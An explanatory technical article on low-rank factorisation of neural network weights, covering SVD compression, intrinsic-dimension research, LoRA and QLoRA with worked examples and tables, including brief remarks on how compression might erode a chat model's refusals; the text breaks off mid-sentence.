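# Low-rank factorisation of neural network weights: LoRA, SVD compression, and their effects on capability and safety

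## Rank, singular values and the two uses of factorised weights

Low-rank factorisation replaces a large matrix with the product of two thinner ones. It has two main uses in neural networks. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a trained model by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small factorised correction to them, which takes far less memory than retraining every weight. Singular value decomposition (SVD) compression shrinks a trained model by factorising the weights themselves and discarding the part that seems to matter least.

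LoRA and SVD compression use the same linear algebra but depend on different assumptions about the model. The difference matters for safety as well as capability, because the weights that store a language model's grammar and knowledge also store its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

### What a weight matrix does

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of often a few thousand numbers. Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture, which passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are grids of numbers learned during training that turn one vector into another.

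Each layer has an attention part, where tokens exchange information, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token alone. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) uses the standard names for the matrices. In attention, the query and key matrices produce vectors whose match determines how much one token draws on another, the value matrix produces the content that passes between them, and the output matrix maps the result back. In the MLP, an up-projection usually widens the vector and a down-projection narrows it again, with a simple nonlinear function in between. Many models add a gate matrix that scales the widened entries. In a 32-layer version of OLMo, an open language model, each attention matrix is 4096×4096, or about 16.8 million weights, and each MLP matrix is 4096×11008, or about 45 million (*Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require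 More Training?*, 2026).

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can output. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (3, 3) turns any input (a, b) into (a+b, 3(a+b)). Every output lies on the line through the origin and (1, 3), so the rank is 1 even though the input has two dimensions. A rank-1 matrix is a column multiplied by a row, here the column (1, 3) and the row (1, 1). A rank-r matrix is a sum of r such products.

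Factorisation can save space when a matrix has low rank. An m×n matrix of rank r equals the product of an m×r matrix and an r×n matrix. The right-hand factor reduces the input to r numbers, and the left-hand factor builds the output from them. But Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method, note that trained weight matrices "typically have full-rank", which for a 4096×4096 matrix means 4,096 independent directions. Factorising such a matrix exactly saves no space, so the question is how well a lower-rank product can approximate it.

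### A singular value decomposition by hand

The SVD answers that question by writing any matrix as a sum of rank-1 components ordered by size. Strang (2005), in *18.06 Linear Algebra, Spring 2005*, his lecture course at MIT, introduces it as "the final and best factorization of a matrix". A page of lecture notes by Sim Vattanac, in *Gilbert Strang SVD*, works through an example small enough to do on paper:

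$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{\top}A = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second matrix, A^T A, determines how much A lengthens each input x, because the squared length of Ax is x^T(A^T A)x. Its eigenvectors are the directions it stretches without turning, and it has two such directions. It stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 45, to (45, 45), and (1, −1) by a factor of 5, to (5, −5). The singular values of A are the square roots of these factors, √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24.

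Now apply A itself to the same two directions. The input (1, 1) gives (3, 9), and (1, −1) gives (3, −1). These outputs are perpendicular, as the inputs were. Multiplying each output column by its input row, and halving because the input directions have squared length 2, splits A into two rank-1 components:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

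For a general matrix W, the same construction gives $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$. The σ's are the singular values in descending order, each v is an input direction of length 1, and each u is the matching output direction.

Truncation keeps the largest components and discards the rest. If we drop the second component of A, the squared errors in the four entries are 2.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 0.25. They add up to 5, the square of the singular value we dropped. The squared entries of A add up to 50, so the truncated matrix keeps 90% of that total, which many papers call "energy".

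### What truncation guarantees

The Eckart–Young theorem says that nobody can do better than this. Among all matrices of rank r, the sum of the top r components has the smallest squared error, and that error equals the sum of the discarded squared singular values:

$$\|W - W_r\|_F^2 = \sum_{i>r} \sigma_i^2$$

It is a strong result about the wrong quantity. Nobody who runs a language model cares about the entries of W as such; they care about what comes out when W multiplies real inputs. As Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, point out, minimising the error in the weights does not directly minimise the error in the layer's output. The 2×2 example shows how bad this can get. On the input (1, 1), the truncated matrix gives (3, 9), which is perfect. On the input (1, −1), the right answer is (3, −1) and the truncated matrix gives (0, 0). If real text mostly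 fed this layer vectors close to (1, −1), a truncation that keeps 90% of the matrix would wipe out nearly all of the layer's output. (Whitening, which rescales the weights by the statistics of their inputs before truncation, addresses this mismatch.)

A change that barely affects a layer's output can also hurt the model's performance on a task. Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, tested this on BERT, a 12-layer language model they had trained to score how similar two sentences are. They sorted each layer's singular values into ten groups by size, removed one group at a time across the whole model, and recorded the loss in performance. Removing the smallest tenth hurt performance about as much as removing the second-largest tenth, so the size of the singular values did not reliably indicate their importance to the task.

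Staats and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on Pythia, an open model, and measured the damage by perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text. A value of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did great damage everywhere, as expected. But in the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle.

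Staats and colleagues also found that the effect of removing small singular values depends on when they are removed. When they removed the smallest tenth from BERT and then fine-tuned it on yes/no reading questions, the final accuracy changed no more than it normally varies between training runs. When they fine-tuned first and then removed the same tenth, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on the small components, and they warn that truncating an aligned model could erase its alignment. The warning is reasonable, but they extrapolate from question answering in a small model and did not test refusals.

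*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports a more extreme case in small models that had learned an algorithm. Truncation to rank 50 kept about 88% of the squared size, or "energy", but accuracy was still at chance and began to recover only around rank 80 to 100. This is weak evidence about large language models, but it shows that keeping 88% of the energy does not necessarily preserve anything close to 88% of the ability.

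### Counting parameters

A 4096×4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-r factorisation of it consists of two factors with 4096r weights each, or 8,192r in total.

| Rank r | Weights in the two factors | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 33,554,432 | 200% |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| 1,638 | 13,418,496 | 80% |
| 1,024 | 8,388,608 | 50% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |

So factorising at full rank doubles the storage, and the method saves nothing until r falls below 2,048. As the 80% row shows, removing a fifth of the weights requires a rank of about 1,638, which means discarding three-fifths of the components. For an m×n matrix the break-even rank is mn/(m+n), which is a larger fraction of full rank for rectangular matrices than for square ones. The 4096×11008 matrices in OLMo's MLP break even at about 2,985.

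These figures assume that both factors are stored in full, which takes more space than necessary. *Pivoting Factorization* (Zhao, Zhang and Cannistraci, 2025) uses the fact that a rank-r matrix contains r independent rows from which all its other rows can be rebuilt. The method stores those r rows and the coefficients for rebuilding the others, which takes r(m+n) − r² + r numbers and loses no information. At rank 2,048, this is about 75% of the size of the original matrix, compared with 100% for the two full factors, and removing a fifth of the weights requires lowering the rank only to about 2,260. Most published compression results use the two full factors, however, so the figures in the table apply to them.

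Papers also define compression ratio differently, so a 50% ratio in one may not be comparable to a 50% ratio in another. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025), a study of privacy, robustness, ethics and fairness in compressed models, bases its ratio on the share of the sum of all singular values that is kept. In the 2×2 example, dropping one component keeps 50% of the components, 75% of the sum of singular values and 90% of the squared size, but it saves no parameters because two factors of two entries each still contain four numbers. The standard measure here is the share of parameters removed.

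### A low-rank change against a low-rank matrix

The last row of the table is a typical LoRA adapter, the pair of thin matrices that LoRA trains and whose product it adds to the frozen weights. At rank 16 it has 131,072 weights, 0.78% of the number in the matrix it modifies. A rank near 16 would be far too low for compression, which has to approximate the whole weight matrix, whereas LoRA only approximates a change to it.

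LoRA assumes that the *change* to the weights can be low-rank. Hu and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis about adaptation, and it is compatible with their statement that the weights themselves have full rank. For example, a model that already writes fluent English may need only a small change in a few directions to summarise medical notes. SVD compression assumes that the weights themselves are nearly low-rank, so that the leading components hold approximately everything the model learned in training. This is a much stronger assumption, and the evidence for plain truncation is mostly against it.

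*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that a 4096×4096 query matrix from Llama-2-7B needed about 2,000 of its 4,096 components to reach 90% of its squared size. Factorising the matrix at rank 2,000 would therefore lose about a tenth of its squared size while reducing the number of weights by only about 2%.

*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) found the same flatness in every attention head of five models, among them Mistral-7B and versions of LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen-2.5. Each head's matrix has at most 64 or 128 components, depending on the model, and a typical head needed between 38 and 75 of them to reach 90%. When the same heads processed actual text, 2 to 11 components were enough. This contrast is probably the most useful fact in this area, because the better compression methods exploit the concentration in the activations (the vectors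 that flow through the model).

Weight matrices can look low-rank on some measures and still be hard to compress by factorisation. *VeFA* (2025) reports that in three older models, including GPT-2 Medium, roughly the top two-thirds of the components hold more than 99% of the energy, but storing two-thirds of the components of a square matrix as factors takes 133% of the original storage. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) finds that weight matrices in several language models have a low *stable rank*, which is the total squared size divided by the square of the largest singular value. But a single large component is enough to make the stable rank low. A 4096×4096 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of about 42, yet reaching 90% of its squared size requires 3,677 components.

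Real weight matrices can concentrate much of their energy in a few directions and still be hard to truncate without large losses. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) found that the top 1% of directions in nine layers of Llama-3.1-8B held 37.6% of the squared energy, which leaves 62% in the rest. The description in *SMoA* (2026), "long-tailed and numerically near full-rank", seems about right.

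LoRA assumes that some low-rank change to the weights will work well, which is not guaranteed. When *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* let every weight change during extended training on code, the resulting changes had ranks 10 to 100 times larger than typical LoRA ranks. As the paper notes, this does not refute LoRA, because a good low-rank change could exist even if unconstrained training does not find it. An adapter whose rank is too small may learn its new task poorly, but it leaves the original weights intact, whereas truncation removes some of the information in them.

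### Measuring what survives

A study of whether compression or fine-tuning destroys refusals has to start from a chat model, which has had further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it rarely refuses requests to begin with. LLaMA-2, which Asante and colleagues test, comes in both forms.

The usual measure in such studies is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Perplexity can't replace it, because a model can still predict ordinary text very well after it has stopped refusing anything. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of capability, because it is an average and can hide large losses on small parts of the text. When Zhu and colleagues split a standard test text into windows of 2,048 tokens, a truncated LLaMA-7B was only modestly worse than the original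 on most windows but far worse on a few.

The two main alternatives to SVD compression are quantisation and pruning. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Pruning sets weights to zero. Zhao and colleagues explain that graphics processors gain no speed from zeros scattered at random, and that the regular patterns that do help, such as two zeros in every group of four weights, need particular hardware. SVD compression instead replaces a weight matrix with two dense factors, which any graphics processor can multiply.

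## Factorised layers and small fine-tuning subspaces, 2013–2020

The assumption behind SVD compression is older than large language models. It comes from speech and image recognition, where researchers found in 2013 and 2014 that they could factorise some of a network's layers with little loss of accuracy. The assumption behind LoRA came later, from experiments that measured how many numbers must be trained before a network can do a task.

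### Predicting most of the weights from a few

In *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013) aimed to make training more efficient by training fewer weights. The largest networks of the time trained on many machines that constantly exchanged updated weights, so training fewer weights would leave less to exchange. Training speed also rose much more slowly than the number of machines. In one system the paper cites, 81 machines sped up training by a factor of 12 and 128 machines by only about 14.

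Denil and colleagues' method writes a weight matrix as a product W = UV, fixes U in advance and trains only V. In an image network, for example, each first-layer unit has a weight for every pixel, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar weights. Training can therefore set the weights at a random sample of pixels, which are held in V, and a smoothing formula held in U can fill in the rest. In deeper layers, where the units have no spatial arrangement, they built U from the correlations between the units' activations.

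In the best case they predicted more than 95% of the weights with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, training only 25% of the weights had a negligible effect on accuracy. Training a small share of the weights does not necessarily make the full weight matrix low-rank. In their networks for handwritten digits, they split each hidden layer's 500 units into ten groups, each with its own U, so the whole matrix can have up to ten times the rank of one group.

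Denil and colleagues also tried training both factors, which did worse than training the full matrix. The comparison is a little unfair, because they pre-trained every other network but not this one, for which they found pre-training unstable.

In *Low-Rank Matrix Factorization for Deep Neural Network Training with High-Dimensional Output Targets* (2013), Sainath, Kingsbury and colleagues trained both factors, but only in the last layer of a speech recogniser. The network sorted sounds into thousands of classes, so its last matrix held most of its weights. If 1,000 units feed 5,000 classes, the matrix has 5 million weights, while a rank-100 factorisation has 600,000. On three speech tasks, the factorisation removed 30–50% of the whole network's parameters and cut training time by roughly as much, without a significant loss in accuracy. But they fixed the rank before training, so the network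 could adapt to it from the start, which is much easier than truncating a full-rank matrix after training.

### Factorising trained image networks

Two papers from the spring of 2014 addressed the harder problem in convolutional networks, whose layers slide small sets of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter has one grid of weights for each channel of its input, such as the red, green and blue of a photograph.

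In *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation* (2014), Denton, Zaremba and colleagues compressed a 15-layer network that classified photographs from ImageNet. Its first layer had 96 filters of 7×7 pixels and three colour channels, and each filter can be written as a 3×49 matrix. They truncated each matrix to rank 1, which leaves one colour mixture multiplied by one spatial pattern. They then grouped the 96 colour mixtures into a few shared ones.

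With six shared colours, plain truncation raised the test error by 16.1%. When they chose the approximation to suit the layer's actual inputs, the increase was only 2.4%, and fine-tuning the layers above brought it down to 0.4%. The first improvement follows from an identity they point out:

$$\|W\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|Wx\|^2 \quad \text{when } x \text{ is random noise of equal strength in every direction}$$

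Plain truncation minimises the error in a layer's output if the layer's input is noise. Denton and colleagues used the measured covariance of the real inputs instead of assuming noise, which removed 85% of the added error without retraining. Whitening, the basis of the better methods for language models, uses the same idea.

They used plain SVD on the fully connected layers, which are ordinary weight matrices and held the vast majority of the network's weights. Truncating the first of these layers to rank 250 removed about 93% of its weights and added 0.84% to the error, while truncating it to rank 950 removed 71% and added 0.09%. The query matrix of Llama-2-7B is much harder to truncate than this layer. The network spent most of its running time in the first two convolutional layers, and each of these ran 2 to 2.5 times faster with less than a 1% drop in accuracy.

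Unless they state otherwise, Denton and colleagues report accuracy after fine-tuning for up to two passes through the ImageNet training set. Most of their results therefore don't show how much accuracy survived the truncation and how much the fine-tuning restored. Compressing the first layer alone raised the error by 0.43% and the second alone by 0.68%, but compressing both with the same settings raised it by 1.5%, more than the sum of the two, even with a round of fine-tuning.

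Jaderberg, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2014), in *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks with Low Rank Expansions*, used a smaller network that recognised single characters in photographs of text. Their method uses rank-1 filters because they require less computation. A 9×9 filter normally needs 81 multiplications at each position, but a rank-1 filter of that size can be replaced by a vertical pass and a horizontal pass of 9 multiplications each. Few trained filters have rank 1, so the method approximates each trained filter by a sum of rank-1 filters and shares part of the computation between filters.

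In their more aggressive setting, they replaced the 128 filters of the second layer with 31 filters in one direction followed by 128 in the other. This cut the layer's weights by 90%, from 497,664 to 49,104, and the same method cut the third layer's by 94%. The network ran 4.5 times faster, and its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.3%. In a milder setting, it ran 2.5 times faster with no loss of accuracy. They did not factorise the first layer, because its filters could not be approximated well this way, or the fourth, because factorising its 1×1 filters would have saved little.

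Jaderberg and colleagues tried training the new layers on labelled characters, but found that this led to overfitting. They instead adjusted the factors until each new layer reproduced the outputs of the old one on the training images. For the same speed-up, this gave a smaller output error than matching the weights. *Convolutional neural networks with low-rank regularization* (2015) later gave an exact formula for the best decomposition of this type and a way to train such networks from scratch.

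*AA-SVD* (Sinha and Fleuret, 2026), which presents a compression method for language models, cites both 2014 papers for the claim that SVD-based methods avoid compute-intensive retraining. The claim is fair for Jaderberg and colleagues' method, although it needed the training images. For Denton and colleagues' method, it depends on whether two passes through ImageNet count as compute-intensive.

### How many numbers a task needs

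The work on fine-tuning instead started by asking how many of a network's weights, of which there may be millions, need to be free to adjust. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduce intrinsic dimension with a toy problem. It has 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100, and the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Because there are only ten conditions, one can move from any solution in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. The problem's intrinsic dimension is the remaining 10.

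Researchers cannot count the conditions in a real network this way, but they can estimate the number using random slices. In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost certainly meet a given plane and miss a given line. In general, a random flat slice of dimension d meets a flat s-dimensional set of solutions in D-dimensional space when d + s is at least D. In the toy problem, a random ten-dimensional slice is therefore enough to find a solution, but a nine-dimensional slice is not.

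To apply this to a network, Li and colleagues collect all D of its weights into one long vector θ. They choose a starting point θ₀ and a random D×d matrix P, and keep both fixed. Training then changes only a vector z of d numbers:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Since z starts at zero, the network starts at θ₀. Each training step adjusts z, and P turns that adjustment into a change to all D weights. The whole training run is repeated with increasing values of d. The measured intrinsic dimension, $d_{90}$, is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

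| Task | Type of network | Weights (D) | $d_{90}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST with random labels | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet | convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

For the digits, $d_{90}$ was 750, in a network with almost 200,000 weights. Across 20 fully connected networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, $d_{90}$ changed by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly all the extra weights in the larger networks were redundant for this task. With random labels there was no pattern to learn, so the network had to memorise 50,000 arbitrary answers, and it needed 3.8 trained numbers for each.

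Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks to test whether a tiny ordinary network could also reach 90% accuracy on handwritten digits, which is a low threshold for that task. At most levels of accuracy, even the best fully connected networks needed more trained parameters than training in a random subspace did, though the gap was narrower for convolutional networks.

The choice of threshold still matters a great deal. Li and colleagues settled on 90% because the dimension needed to fully match ordinary training varied widely and could be nearly as large as D. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to reach 90% of a weaker network's accuracy, but 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for allowing some tolerance. It defines the intrinsic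 dimension as the smallest d at which a random slice meets the solution set with probability one. Under that definition, any bounded solution set has the largest possible intrinsic dimension, however many solutions it contains. The paper suggests looser definitions for practical use, and the 90% threshold works as one of these.

The ImageNet result also weakens the claim that learning is generally low-dimensional. With 500,000 trainable parameters, about 40% as many as the network has weights, accuracy reached 34%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary training.

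### Starting from a trained language model

All of those networks started from random weights. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) ran the same procedure with θ₀ set to the weights of a pre-trained language model, so $d_{90}$ measures how much further adjustment a task needs.

Storing P was the main practical obstacle. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, a dense P with d = 1,000 would take up 1.42 terabytes. They instead used the Fastfood transform, which multiplies by a chain of simple matrices (random sign flips, a shuffle, random rescaling and a fixed mixing step) without storing P. They also tried a layer-aware variant that uses some of its d numbers to scale the change to each layer.

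They chose two tasks, MRPC and QQP. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The table gives $d_{90}$ for each task.

| Model | MRPC, layer-aware | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-aware | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
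| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

Training 207 numbers is enough to bring RoBERTa-Large to 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on MRPC. In the layer-aware columns, the larger version of each model needs fewer numbers than the smaller one. The same is true of the plain method, except for BERT-Large on MRPC. Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that larger models tended to need fewer numbers across a wider range of models. But those models also differed in how they were pre-trained, and a controlled comparison would have required training many models from scratch.

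In their one controlled experiment on the effect of pre-training, they trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ on six tasks after every 10,000 updates. $d_{90}$ fell steadily as training went on, although the model never saw those tasks during pre-training, and it stayed higher for the harder ones. This is the best evidence in the paper for the view that the model learns most of what it needs for a task in pre-training, and that fine-tuning makes only a small correction.

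The 90% threshold is more lenient than it sounds. In the paper's example, a model that reaches 85% accuracy with full fine-tuning has to reach only 76.5%. On a yes/no task where guessing scores 50%, that is about three-quarters of full fine-tuning's gain over guessing. The word "Explains" in the title is also too strong. The experiments show that a small random subspace contains a good solution and that training confined to the subspace can find it. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had proved that ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, stays in such a small subspace.

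### Few trained numbers and low rank

Hu and colleagues drew on these results when they proposed LoRA in 2021, but a small intrinsic dimension does not imply that the change to each weight matrix has low rank. Suppose d = 1, so that training adjusts a single number z. The change to the network is then z times one random vector with an entry for every weight. The entries for a 4096×4096 weight matrix form a random matrix of the same size, so the change to that matrix has full rank, 4,096, with probability one.

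But a rank-1 change to the same matrix takes 8,192 trained numbers, about 40 times as many as RoBERTa-Large needed for all of MRPC. Training those numbers can produce any rank-1 change, whereas a random slice's directions are fixed before training begins. Aghajanyan and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning can succeed with very few trained numbers, but they did not test whether it can succeed with low-rank changes in particular.

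## LoRA from 2021: how low-rank fine-tuning works

Hu and colleagues at Microsoft designed LoRA to avoid storing a complete model for every task. Each fully fine-tuned version of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 took up 350 GB. Other methods needed less storage but had drawbacks. Adapter layers are small trained layers inserted between the existing ones. They have to run in sequence, which on GPT-2 Medium added 21% or 30%, depending on the design, to the time the trained model took to process a single short input. Prefix tuning trains vectors that take the place of tokens in the prompt. This leaves less room for input, and Hu and colleagues found the method hard to train.

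### A trained product beside each frozen matrix

LoRA leaves an m×n weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad B \text{ is } m\times r, \quad A \text{ is } r\times n$$

The user chooses the rank r before training. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts. For an input x, the layer computes

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$$

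The layer adds the adapter's output to the frozen matrix's output. It computes Ax first, so it doesn't need to form the full product BA during training.

Before training, the entries of A are small random numbers and the entries of B are all zero. The product BA is therefore zero, so the model's first outputs are exactly the same as the original model's.

Starting both factors at zero would also give the original model, but it could never learn anything. To see why, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W', which full fine-tuning would use to update the whole matrix. By the chain rule, the gradients for the two factors are

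$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G$$

The gradient for each matrix includes the other as a factor, so if A and B both started at zero, their gradients would be zero and neither would change. If A starts with random values and B starts at zero, B changes at the first update, and A begins to change once B is nonzero.

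For example, take a 2×2 layer with r = α = 1, A = (0.5, 0.5) and the input x = (1, 2). Suppose the loss would fall if the first output went down and the second went up, so that its gradient with respect to the outputs is (1, −1). Then:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad GA^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 \\ -1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^{\top}G = (0,\ 0)$$

A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 leaves A unchanged and sets B to (−0.15, 0.15). The adapter now adds (−0.225, 0.225) to the output for x, moving both entries in the right direction.

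In this first step, LoRA can change each row of W only along (0.5, 0.5), the direction that A happened to start with. This resembles the random slices used to measure intrinsic dimension. *LoRA Primer*, a guide from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers LoRA training, describes LoRA as "just a random projection of the parameter space". That description fits the first step better than the later ones, because training also changes A after the first step.

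### Where the saving comes from

Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient for every weight it trains. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) cites the memory these averages take as a main motivation for LoRA, which reduces the requirement to three numbers per adapter weight. For a 4096×4096 matrix, three numbers per trained weight come to about 50 million under full fine-tuning and 393,216 for a rank-16 adapter.

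The frozen weights still have to be in memory, because every input passes through them. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 with LoRA, memory use fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is what 175 billion weights take up at two bytes each, so lowering the rank further could have saved almost no more memory.

LoRA also saves some computation. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts the operations for an N×N matrix. Full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to the previous layer and N² to compute the gradient for the weights, or 3N² in all. LoRA skips the last of these and adds 6Nr for the adapter:

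$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} \approx \frac{2}{3} \quad \text{when } r \ll N$$

LoRA never needs to compute G, the gradient of the full weight matrix, because for a single input GA^T is the output gradient multiplied by each of the r numbers in Ax. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, a LoRA training step therefore takes 67.4% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so each token took about 25% less time.

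### Merging an adapter or serving many

After training, one can replace W with W + (α/r)BA. The merged model has the same shape and speed as the original, which was LoRA's main advantage over adapter layers. To switch tasks, one subtracts (α/r)BA and adds the new task's product.

The adapters can instead be kept separate from the base model. At rank 4 on the query and value matrices, a GPT-3 adapter took up about 35 MB, a ten-thousandth of the model's size. A hundred fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 would need 35 TB as full copies but only 354 GB as one model with a hundred adapters.

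A merged model can serve only one task at a time, so requests for different tasks cannot share a batch. With separate adapters, a server can compute Wx for a whole batch and then add each user's own BAx, which requires extra multiplications by the thin matrices A and B. Hu and colleagues mentioned this option in 2021, and Thinking Machines note that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now support it.

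### The GPT-3 experiments

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3 on three tasks. In WikiSQL the model turns a question into a database query, in MNLI it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SAMSum it summarises a chat. The table gives accuracy for WikiSQL and MNLI, and word overlap with a human summary for SAMSum.

| Method | Trained weights | WikiSQL | MNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
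| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 million | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| Bias terms only | 14.2 million | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 |
| Prefix tuning in every layer | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

Scores varied between runs by about 0.5 on WikiSQL, 0.1 on MNLI and 0.2 on SAMSum. LoRA therefore tied with full fine-tuning on WikiSQL and beat it on the other two, although it compared less well in later tests on harder material.

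They also varied the rank and the choice of attention matrices. The results for WikiSQL were as follows:

| Matrices with adapters | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| Query, key, value and output | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |

The choice of matrices mattered more than the rank. Adapting both the query and value matrices at rank 4 scored 3.3 points higher than adapting only the query matrices at rank 8, which trains the same number of weights. With adapters on all four types of matrix, going from rank 1 to rank 64 raised the number of trained weights from 9.4 million to 604 million but did not improve the score. On MNLI, however, every combination scored between 90.7 and 91.7.

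GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, needed a slightly higher rank to write restaurant descriptions from tables of facts. Its validation loss fell from 1.23 at rank 1 to 1.16 at rank 16, then stayed flat up to rank 1,024, the full rank of its attention matrices.

These are narrow tasks, and rank 1 might well fail on broader ones. Hu and colleagues make the same point, and expect that retraining the whole model would beat using a small rank if the new task were in a different language from the training data.

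"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" examined one query matrix from the middle of GPT-3 to see what an adapter had learned. The matrix's size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, was 61.95. The rank-4 change that LoRA had learned had a size of 6.91, but the part of the original matrix in the same directions measured only 0.32, so the adapter had strengthened those directions by a factor of about 21.5. The part of the original matrix in four random directions measured only 0.02, so the adapter's directions were not arbitrary. They were still far weaker in the original matrix than its own top four directions, which measured 21.67.

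Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA amplifies features the model had learned but not emphasised. The evidence comes from a small part of one model, but it fits the later finding that fine-tuning relies on the small singular components.

### QLoRA: a 4-bit model with 16-bit adapters

LoRA removes most of the optimiser's memory, which leaves the frozen model as the largest use of memory. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) reduced this in *QLoRA* by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each. They report that fully fine-tuning LLaMA-65B at 16 bits takes more than 780 GB of memory, or 12 bytes per weight. QLoRA takes less than 48 GB, which fits on a single large graphics processor.

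The earlier quantisation methods they cite worked only for running a model and broke down in training. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so a small gradient step would usually be lost in rounding. LoRA avoids the problem because the quantised weights never have to change. For each multiplication, QLoRA converts W back to 16 bits and adds the 16-bit adapter:

$$h = \mathrm{dequantise}(W_{4\text{-bit}})\,x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

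Gradients pass back through the converted weights, but training updates only A and B.

QLoRA stores weights in 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), a format that spaces its 16 values so that each covers about the same share of a bell curve. Trained weights roughly follow such a curve around zero, so evenly spaced values would waste precision on the sparse tails. QLoRA also divides the weights into blocks of 64 and rescales each block by its largest absolute value, so a single outlier can reduce precision only in its own block.

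Each block needs a stored scaling constant. At 32 bits, this adds half a bit to every weight. QLoRA therefore quantises the constants as well, to 8 bits in groups of 256:

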